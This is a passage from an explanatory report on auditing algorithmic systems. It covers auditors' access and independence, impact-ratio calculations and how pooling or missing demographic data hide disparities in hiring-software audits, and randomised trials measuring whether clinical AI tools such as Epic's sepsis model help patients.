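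The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness and the cost of an audit as their biggest obstacles. Several interviewees said that a company that discovers discrimination may have to fix it or defend itself in court, so its lawyers would prefer not to look. Meredith Whittaker, then of the AI Now Institute, called this "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". Respondents ranked a legal duty to audit first among 13 possible regulations, and 95% favoured such a duty at least for high-stakes systems.

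### What the auditor can see

An audit's conclusions depend on what the auditor can examine. Auditors may have one or more of four kinds of access.

| Access | What it lets an auditor conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: the auditor submits test cases and compares the outputs | The system can produce wrong or unequal outputs | How often real people receive such outputs, and what happens to them |
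| Outcome records: scores, decisions and later events for real people | How large a disparity is and whom it affects | Often, whether the software or the staff caused it |
| Model and code | Which inputs and rules produce the disparity, and how a change would alter the scores | Whether anyone acted on the scores |
| Staff and documents | Who chose the objective, what they knew and how they use the outputs | How many people came to harm |

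An auditor with the code may learn less than one with good records, so the table does not rank the kinds of access by how much they reveal. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' later illnesses. An engineer who had only the code would have found a program that predicted costs, as intended. In Allegheny County, the ACLU had the data and the model's weights, so it could examine how the household rules changed who counted as high-risk. But it would have had to ask the staff how much they relied on the score in a particular family's case.

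Practising auditors seem to agree that outcomes matter more than code. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked respondents whether bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and treat the code and methods as unimportant. Of all respondents, 74% disagreed, compared with 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors, though each of these two groups had only about a dozen people.

Auditors often lack outcome records. In the survey, 40% of auditors said they needed but lacked access to a system's outputs or decisions, and 42% said the same of reports of harm after deployment. Access depends heavily on the auditor's relationship to the company. No first-party auditor lacked the necessary data or technical access, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. First-party auditors, who are the company's own employees, therefore have the best access to a system, but they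 are also the least free to publish what they find.

Auditors hired by the company are not guaranteed much access either. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned O'Neil's firm ORCAA to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* reports that the audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. ORCAA also interviewed people inside and outside the company, which gave it the fourth kind of access in the table, but it lacked the second and third. It could identify concerns about the product but not measure how applicants had fared.

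Outsiders without a contract usually collect their own data, at some legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. In the United States, automated data collection may violate a website's terms of service, which on some readings also violates the federal anti-hacking law. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate that law, but a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said courts were divided and the work still carried legal risk.

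To protect trade secrets, companies often refuse to give auditors access. *Outsider Oversight* answers this by comparing audit systems in fields that include finance, food, toys and nursing homes, all of which give auditors some access to confidential information. NIST, for example, tests companies' face recognition models through a special interface, without taking the models apart.

The same programme shows that access alone is not enough. NIST tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, although it had the access to do so. In 2019, after the Gender Shades tests had drawn attention to the problem, NIST reported that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

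The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The Digital Omnibus may have narrowed auditors' access to other data. It lets AI providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, but no other party may have access to that data. This seems to rule out passing it to an outside auditor under this exception. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so an auditor who later checks the correction might find that the evidence no longer exists.

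### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. The Digital Services Act and SB 813 both let the audited company pay the auditor, but ban fees that depend on the result. The Digital Services Act also bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit, and limits each auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. Neither law removes the main incentive, since a company can still decline to rehire a strict auditor.

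*Outsider Oversight* reviews evidence from older industries on what makes auditors lenient. When car owners can choose who inspects their vehicles, they prefer lenient inspectors, and testing stations that fail too many cars lose customers. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories found that inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Several studies also found more favourable judgments when the assessor sold other services. Emissions testers with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed, and consultants who also sold other services to a company recommended higher pay for its chief executive.

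The findings are inconsistent. One study of accountants found that the chance to sell other services lowered the quality of routine audits but not of expert reports on company takeovers. Forcing auditors to rotate has had mixed results, because a new auditor brings a fresh look but lacks the previous auditor's knowledge of the client. That loss could be serious in AI audits, because just learning how a large platform stores data on housing advertisements could take an auditor months.

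Who controls the scope of an audit can matter as much as who pays for it. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory inspections found that they missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents inspectors saw and the workers they interviewed. *Outsider Oversight* concludes that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. These conditions are a better test of independence than whether the auditor works for a separate firm.

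### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of these studies compare auditors who already worked under different conditions, so other differences between them could explain the results. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan avoided this problem with a randomised experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

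The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Researchers working with the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the rest continued as before.

For plants in the new system, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
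- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

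Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. This modest reduction came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which were also the plants most likely to face severe penalties.

*Outsider Oversight* cites the experiment as evidence about who pays the auditor. That reading is too narrow, because the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised all at once. It shows that the combined changes worked, but not that a central fund alone, without random assignment or repeat measurements, would have achieved as much.

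The finding about auditors probably applies to AI better than the finding about pollution does. AI auditors who depend on repeat business have the same reason to please their clients. Repeat checks could be easier for AI, because a second auditor can run the same calculation on the same records if the company has kept them, whereas emissions from a chimney vary from day to day.

The first difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI audits is the measure. Gujarat's auditors measured particulate matter against a legal limit, so a second reading could show that the first was false. An AI auditor can choose a narrow measure, report it accurately and still miss the harm. An accurate audit of the health care algorithm's cost predictions would have cleared it, and repeating the audit would have confirmed the result.

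Random assignment also requires a legal duty to be audited, because otherwise a company that disliked its assigned auditor could skip the audit. California has no such duty. The plants cleaned up under a regulator that could punish them. Without a comparable regulator, more honest AI audits might produce better reports without changing the systems. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes that the organisation did not make.

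### The charge of audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for weak or narrow audits that make an organisation look accountable. HireVue's audit is a frequent example. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results, and HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Another hiring software company, pymetrics, promoted a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and several of its employees had co-written. Researchers objected in an open letter, although pymetrics had at least allowed publication of the full methods and results.

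Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested with a method used by the ACLU. Even if true, this would not answer the main complaint against the company, that it had collected people's photographs without permission.

Defenders of auditing reply that similar scandals in finance led to closer supervision of auditors. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from it, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. For AI, the usual proposals are common standards, accreditation and random checks, though the evidence for them is uneven.

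Standards are needed because only 7% of auditors in the field scan used a standardised framework and set of tools, so "audited" has no consistent meaning. But experience in food safety suggests that written rules are not enough. Inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. Very detailed rules can also encourage auditors to tick boxes and ignore unusual problems.

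The field scan's respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define exactly what an AI audit involves. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that a vague audit requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses", while O'Neil worried that a legal definition would be too narrow. O'Neil's worry seems more serious for harm audits, because a fixed list of measures would leave out harms nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it.

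Accreditation has weaker support. In *Outsider Oversight*'s comparison, every system in which the audited party selects and pays a third-party auditor also accredits its auditors, but this shows only that the practice is common. Studies of licensing, a related practice, found that stricter requirements did not improve the quality of accountants or the results of dental care. The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger. When the new board began inspecting US audit firms, some of the weaker ones left the market and average quality rose. Auditors subject to its inspections also did better work than those who were not. Together with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this suggests that auditors improve when they expect someone to check their work, regardless of their credentials.

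Secret audits are hard to check. Of the 43 auditors asked for links to their work in the field scan, only four provided audit results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a register of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants. Companies could keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but they could no longer publish only the favourable audits. Disclosure has had mixed results in restaurants, where hygiene grades sometimes became inflated and took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. Disclosing AI audits would still let a second auditor see which harms the first had left out.

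California has mainly adopted the accreditation part of this programme. Its agency can remove a registered auditor after investigating an alleged violation, and designated organisations must send the agency an annual summary of their methods. The law does not require the agency to repeat a random sample of audits, so a false report may go unnoticed unless someone with inside knowledge complains.

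## Measuring unequal outcomes in the records of a system in use

An auditor who has a system's outcome records can count how often the system favoured each group. In US hiring, auditors base this calculation on a rule that federal regulators adopted in 1978, long before employers screened applicants with machine learning. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which records the auditor combines and how many of them lack the person's race or sex.

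### The impact ratio and the significance test

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a system recommends or advances. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

selection rate = applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted jointly. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal employment discrimination law and has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

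The ratio can mislead when few people apply. If an employer selects 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting two more people would close the gap. Auditors therefore also check whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The standard check is a two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group and s₂ is the rate of the group compared with it. The two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The square root gives the typical size of a chance gap if both groups had the same prospects. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. In the example with 20 applicants, z is 0.9, so the gap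 could easily be due to chance.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a company selects 50% of 100,000 White applicants and 49% of 100,000 Black applicants, z is about 4.5, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference serious. Adverse impact in the full sense therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z.

The result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lenient first-round filter advances 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity. But an auditor who compared rejection rates would find that the filter rejects the second group twice as often, at 4% rather than 2%.

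### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that a company's software screens applicants for two jobs, and that 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for each.

| Records | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67, for Black applicants | 8.9 |
| Job B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83, for White applicants | 4.5 |
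| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.91, for Black applicants | 3.2 |

For job A, the combined selection rate is 50%, so the typical gap due to chance is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002), or about 0.022. The actual gap of 0.2 is 8.9 times as large, so job A has an adverse impact on Black applicants. Job B has no adverse impact on anyone because its ratio is above 0.8.

When the auditor pools the two jobs, the ratio rises to 0.91 and the disparity in job A disappears from the results. If Black applicants for job A had advanced at the same rate as White applicants, 200 more of them would have advanced. The favourable results in job B don't help those 200 people, who may never have applied for it.

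Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose the selection rate is 80% for every group in job C and 20% for every group in job D. If 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose job C, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose job D, and the rest of each group choose the other job, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although the two groups have the same selection rate within each job. An auditor with only the pooled figures cannot tell whether they hide a disparity or exaggerate one.

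### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling had concealed disparities in real records. The records came from pymetrics, the hiring software company that had promoted an audit it paid for. The records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

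Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

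The researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and nobody could have read them all. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since employers decided how to use the results, and some asked for finer grades than yes or no.

The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. That makes the study more independent than the audit pymetrics had funded. However, the agreement barred the researchers from sharing the data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. The researchers also worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing records voluntarily.

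Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers also pooled every position and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US rules. The company-funded audit examined seven models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

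Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the federal guidelines, which were designed for judging one employer's selection for one job. When they analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions with enough data on race.

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions remaining after correction |
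|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction addresses the false alarms that arise when an auditor runs many tests. A test with a 5% false alarm rate could produce dozens of them across 772 positions, even if nobody was treated unequally. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance and applies a stricter standard than the usual 5% to each. The method is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results accepted as significant.

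The corrected figures are the better estimate of how widespread adverse impact is. An applicant or regulator concerned with a single job has less reason to use them, because the number of other jobs the vendor serves is irrelevant to that case. The researchers similarly note that the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers based on the uncorrected results.

The affected positions attracted many applications, so 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models at these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. The number for Asian people is larger because far more of them applied.

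Grouping jobs by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold as a group, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Each of those ratios comes from at most ten positions.

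Splitting the applicants by sex alone would also have revealed little, since only 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. Yet 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase may come simply from dividing people into more groups, which makes it more likely that one small group will have an unusually high rate against which all the others are compared.

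These findings don't necessarily contradict the audit of seven models. Pymetrics may well have balanced its models on the data it had during training, but the people who applied once employers began using them may have been different. The 1,746 positions also shared 555 models, so one unbalanced model could account for several of the affected positions.

### Repeated rejection of the same people

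Another possible harm in these records is that some people get no recommendation anywhere they apply. Comparisons between groups cannot detect this harm, which Bommasani and colleagues call "systemic rejection". It could happen because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any other job they applied for in that time. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, so a second application could receive the same score as the first. Few applicants were in that situation, however, and most of the analysis concerns different models that scored the same game results.

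Some applicants would fail everywhere through bad luck alone. The researchers therefore calculated how often this would happen if each position kept its own selection rate but made its decisions independently of the others. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the baseline is:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, a person who applied to four positions would have a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected by all of them. In the records, 10% of people who applied to four were rejected by all four. The researchers used a more exact baseline, calculated from the selection rates of the positions each person applied to. The observed rate of being rejected everywhere was higher than this baseline, whatever the number of applications.

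The paper's most prominent figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people submitted that many. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not have been passed over repeatedly.

To see whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The results were close to what would be expected if employers made their decisions independently. Among applicants with two applications, for example, 58.2% received no response from either employer, against a predicted 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data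 may be distinctive of centralised screening.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they never shared software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding. The records show that the same people fail repeatedly more often than expected by chance, but not how much of this is due to the shared vendor.

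A simulation provides some evidence that these people were not simply unsuitable for every job. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants against 495 of its models. Every one of the 939 applicants with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. This left 145 models on average. A person choosing at random from these would need 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation would still only put the application in front of a recruiter.

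### What employers in New York published

Few outsiders get records like these. Most public figures on hiring software come from the bias audits that employers post under New York City's Local Law 144. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers the 116 audits its researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Each audit covers one tool and position, and together they appeared in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which has a position on these issues, but the team published its data and code so others can check the figures.

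The law requires selection rates and impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined, but does not require the ratios to reach any particular level. Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a lower selection rate than White applicants. In the rest, the disadvantaged group and the comparison group varied without a clear trend.

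These numbers are weaker evidence about real applicants than they appear to be. About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of actual use. The law lets an auditor pool such records from many employers and kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and they could not identify the job in 62% of audits.

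Pooling data in New York has the same weakness as in the pymetrics study. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between positions, and that its worked example appears to merge data from different employers.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few historical records. Some of this data had no evident connection with the tool's effects. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which by design favours no group, so an impact ratio close to 1 would reflect the function rather than the tool. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

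The researchers also found what they call silent duplicates, which are identical results presented as if they came from separate analyses. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for tools made by HireVue. All the duplicates were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. The researchers could not determine the cause in every case. Employers can legally pool data, which could explain some of the duplicates, but a reader who saw good results from four employers might still mistake a single analysis for four separate ones.

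Auditors of software that scores applicants report a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and they are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, including at the thresholds employers use.

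Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Most of these cases came from one firm's method of combining data, which sometimes made a less selected group the standard for comparison. For two of the tools, which detect plagiarism and analyse images, applicants would not want to be selected, so a high selection rate was unfavourable. Anyone comparing ratios across audits without reading the notes would misinterpret both kinds of result.

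Some of the claims about the audits were still sweeping. One dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green, meaning "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even though data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### How far missing data can move the ratio

In 83% of the New York audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. The system scored these applicants like everyone else, but the audits left them out of every group's selection rate.

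Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could change the result. Suppose that an audit knows of a applicants from a group, of whom the system selected b, and that x applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the system selected none of them. It is highest if all x belong to it and the system selected every one:

b ÷ (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (b + x) ÷ (a + x)

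Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group, which the method holds fixed, gives bounds on the impact ratio.

If a system selected 100 of a group's 200 known applicants, and the most selected group had a rate of 55%, the audit would report a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 0.91, and the employer would seem to have nothing to worry about. But suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their group. If they all belonged to this one, its selection rate could be as low as 100 ÷ 300, or 33%, if none of them were selected, and as high as 200 ÷ 300, or 67%, if all of them were. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. A ratio of 0.61 would be a serious disparity. At 1.21, this would be the most selected group, and the auditor would have to measure the others against it.

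Across the audits that reported how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. That bound assumes that all the missing people belonged to one group, which is unlikely, and that they all received the same result, which is even less likely. The figure therefore does not mean that there was a hidden disparity in 70% of cases.

The researchers therefore also tried a milder assumption, that people with missing information divide into groups in the same proportions as everyone else. If the group in the example makes up 20% of the applicants whose group is known, it would gain only 20 of the 100 people with missing information. Its selection rate would then be between 100 ÷ 220 and 120 ÷ 220, and its ratio between 0.83 and 0.99, so the original conclusion still holds. Across the audits, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%.

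Which assumption is more accurate depends on why people leave the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on collecting such data and concluded that people whose data is missing probably differ from those whose data is known. For example, if applicants who expect discrimination are more reluctant to state their race, disadvantaged groups would make up a larger share of the missing data than of the known data.

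An auditor can narrow the bounds without guessing anyone's race, because the records contain the system's decision on every applicant. The researchers recommend publishing the selection rate of people whose group is unknown. If the system selected 50 of the 100 applicants whose group is unknown in the example, at most 50 selected and 50 rejected applicants could be added to the group. The group's selection rate would then be between 100 ÷ 250 and 150 ÷ 250, and the ratio between 0.73 and 1.09. This range is still too wide to be conclusive, but it is much narrower than before, and the company has to provide only one more number.

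The pymetrics study has the same problem, because about 60% of its applicants did not report their race. For every Black applicant, there were roughly 17 of unknown race. Bounds calculated for the whole dataset would cover almost every possible ratio. The bounds for individual jobs may be narrower, because some employers did not let pymetrics ask about race and the analysis excludes jobs with too little data.

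Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected people who left the question blank or positions with too few answers. This reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected but less so for the share of positions, since complete data could move a position's ratio in either direction.

### What a disparity leaves open

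An employer with an impact ratio below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, allows claims over practices that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, sets out how a court decides such a claim:

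1. The person bringing the claim must show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant must show that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

An impact ratio helps with only the first of the three steps. Bommasani and colleagues state that they could not determine whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative available, because they could not see how it developed its models.

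The opinion, issued in June 2026, would make these claims much harder to win. It calls the EEOC's guidelines, including the 1978 ones, unconstitutional on the grounds that they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers to make decisions based on race. According to the Justice Department's announcement, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

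However, the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or remove claims by private individuals or under state law. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the proposal was with the White House for review. Rescinding them would weaken the official standing of the 0.8 threshold, but auditors could still calculate the ratio, and New York's law would continue to require them to.

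A disparity also does not show whether a tool is valid, meaning whether it identifies people who would do the job well. A sound test of a necessary skill can produce a low ratio if applicants from one group have had less chance to learn that skill, and a useless test can produce a perfect ratio, as random scores did in the New York audit. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not judge whether the models recommended the right people.

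Nor does a good ratio rule out harm, as the health care algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study illustrates.

The cause of a disparity is harder to establish than its size. In the pymetrics data, the models issued unequal recommendations, but each model learned from employees the client had chosen. The inequality could therefore come from that choice, from the games or from differences between applicants. The records also end at the recommendation, so they do not show who got the job.

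Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, states that the tools "increase racial bias", which these records cannot establish. The study does not compare the outcomes with how the same employers would have chosen without the tools. Recruiters reading 2,404 applications by hand might have produced a smaller or larger disparity.

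## Showing that the system caused the harm

Recruiters, caseworkers and doctors made harmful decisions before they had software, so an auditor has to work out how much harm the system added.

### Choosing the comparison

Statisticians write Y(1) for what happens to a person with the system and Y(0) for what would happen to the same person without it. The system's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but any record contains only one of the two. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, apply this framework to software that informs official decisions. Auditors can't calculate the effect on one person, but they can estimate the average over a group:

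average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The average effect is a net figure, so it is zero for a system that spares 100 people a wrongful decision and causes one for 100 others.

"Without it" can also mean several things, and the history of one hospital product shows how much the choice of meaning matters. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US medical records software vendor, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff to high scores. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

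Whether patients were better off with the model depends on the alternative:

- If nobody had been watching for sepsis, all 843 cases that the model caught would count in its favour.
- Doctors were watching, however, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated promptly.
- Compared with a better model, the original probably did worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran Epic's first and second versions on the same patients at four US health systems. They measured how often each version would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The original scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and its replacement between 0.82 and 0.92.

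More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. When a hospital is deciding whether to switch a system off, the relevant comparison is with whatever would replace it. The existence of a better model matters more in a dispute over whether the hospital should have chosen differently, much as less discriminatory alternatives matter in US employment law.

None of these figures shows that the model harmed patients. The Michigan study measured accuracy, and the model harmed a patient by missing a case only if staff would have acted sooner without it. That could happen if they took the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if constant false alarms led them to ignore the model. The study raised alert fatigue as a concern but did not compare patients whose doctors received alerts with those whose doctors did not.

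### Randomised rollout

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, tested Epic's sepsis alerts by randomly dividing 598 emergency patients into two groups, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Staff received alerts about 285 of the patients, while the software silenced its alerts for the other 313. MetroHealth reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

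MetroHealth's own doctors ran this small trial at one site. It is still better evidence about harm than the Michigan study, and unlike that study, it suggests the model helped. A model can miss most cases and still help if it speeds up treatment for some of the cases it catches.

Randomisation works because only chance decides who is exposed to the system, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The auditor needs a record of everyone's assignment and outcome. Comparing the groups gives the average effect of having the system in that place, with those staff.

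A recent trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, shows the strengths and limits of this design. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer with three years of training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at several points in a visit. It then displays a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

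*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

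Fewer errors in the notes need not mean healthier patients, so a later trial made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They analysed 9,347 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

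The raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, but the adjusted estimate favours using it. At some clinics, the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients. At one, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw an officer without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, where a figure below 1 favours the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish any effect. In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

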